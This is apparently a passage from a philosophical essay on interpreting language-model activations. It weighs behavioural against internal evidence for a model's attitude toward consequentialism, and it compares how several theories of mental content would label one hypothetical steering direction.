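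Finding out which attitude a model has would require observing what it does in different situations. Friedman and Duede suggest varying its training, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of a conversation it can see. They compare this with research on electric fish. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to signals that covered the whole body, then watched the fish hunt and realised that signals from prey cover a much smaller area. When they used those signals in their research, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

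For a stance, a researcher could give the model a charity's budget to spend and see whether it still follows consequentialism when the sums are large or a donor has been promised something. This would help distinguish acceptance, which should vary with the stakes, from belief, which should change only with the evidence. But a model playing a consequentialist could spend the money the same way as one whose default character is consequentialist. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer internal evidence partly because they think a language model's behaviour is limited, although this is less true of models that act as agents. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, so they disagree with Herrmann and Levinstein mainly about which kind of evidence should come first.

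### Different verdicts on one direction

Suppose researchers run more tests on the example direction and find that steering along it strengthens the model's act-consequentialist inferences on new subjects and makes it mention Bentham more often. They also find that removing the direction mainly harms the model's predictions of utilitarian authors' names. The model uses the direction to process the word "consequentialism", but mistakenly classifies rule consequentialism as a rival theory. The direction's distances from those for other moral theories match the corresponding distances in a second model.

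| Account | Deciding evidence | What the direction stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Dretske) | A high reading guarantees only that a text has at least one of the properties | Consequentialism or the cost–benefit style |
| Dependence between causes (Fodor) | Whether the response to style depends on the response to stance | Unknown without further training |
| Possession conditions (Peacocke) | The two inferences | Act consequentialism |
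| Function (Millikan, Shea) | The predictions that get worse without it | Membership of the utilitarian tradition |
| Community usage (Burge) | Its connection to the word | Consequentialism of every kind, which the model partly misunderstands |
| Distances (Laakso and Cottrell) | The match with the second model | Whatever the second model's direction stands for |
| Convex regions (Gärdenfors) | Its high reading for partial cases | A blend of stance and style |
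| Harding's criteria | Changes in style that accompany changes in stance | Possibly indeterminate |

Better training texts could remove some of these disagreements. If a direction from a fully crossed collection responded only to the stance and mainly helped the model predict verdicts, the accounts based on information, inference and function would all support interpreting the direction as some form of consequentialism.

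They could still disagree with Burge's account about which form it is, and no experiment on the activations could settle that, because the disagreement is about whether other people's usage matters. A researcher who wants to predict the model's verdicts should go by its inferences and label the direction "act consequentialism". Someone studying whether the model gets moral philosophy wrong needs the philosophers' meaning of the word, because otherwise the model's treatment of rule consequentialism would not count as a mistake.
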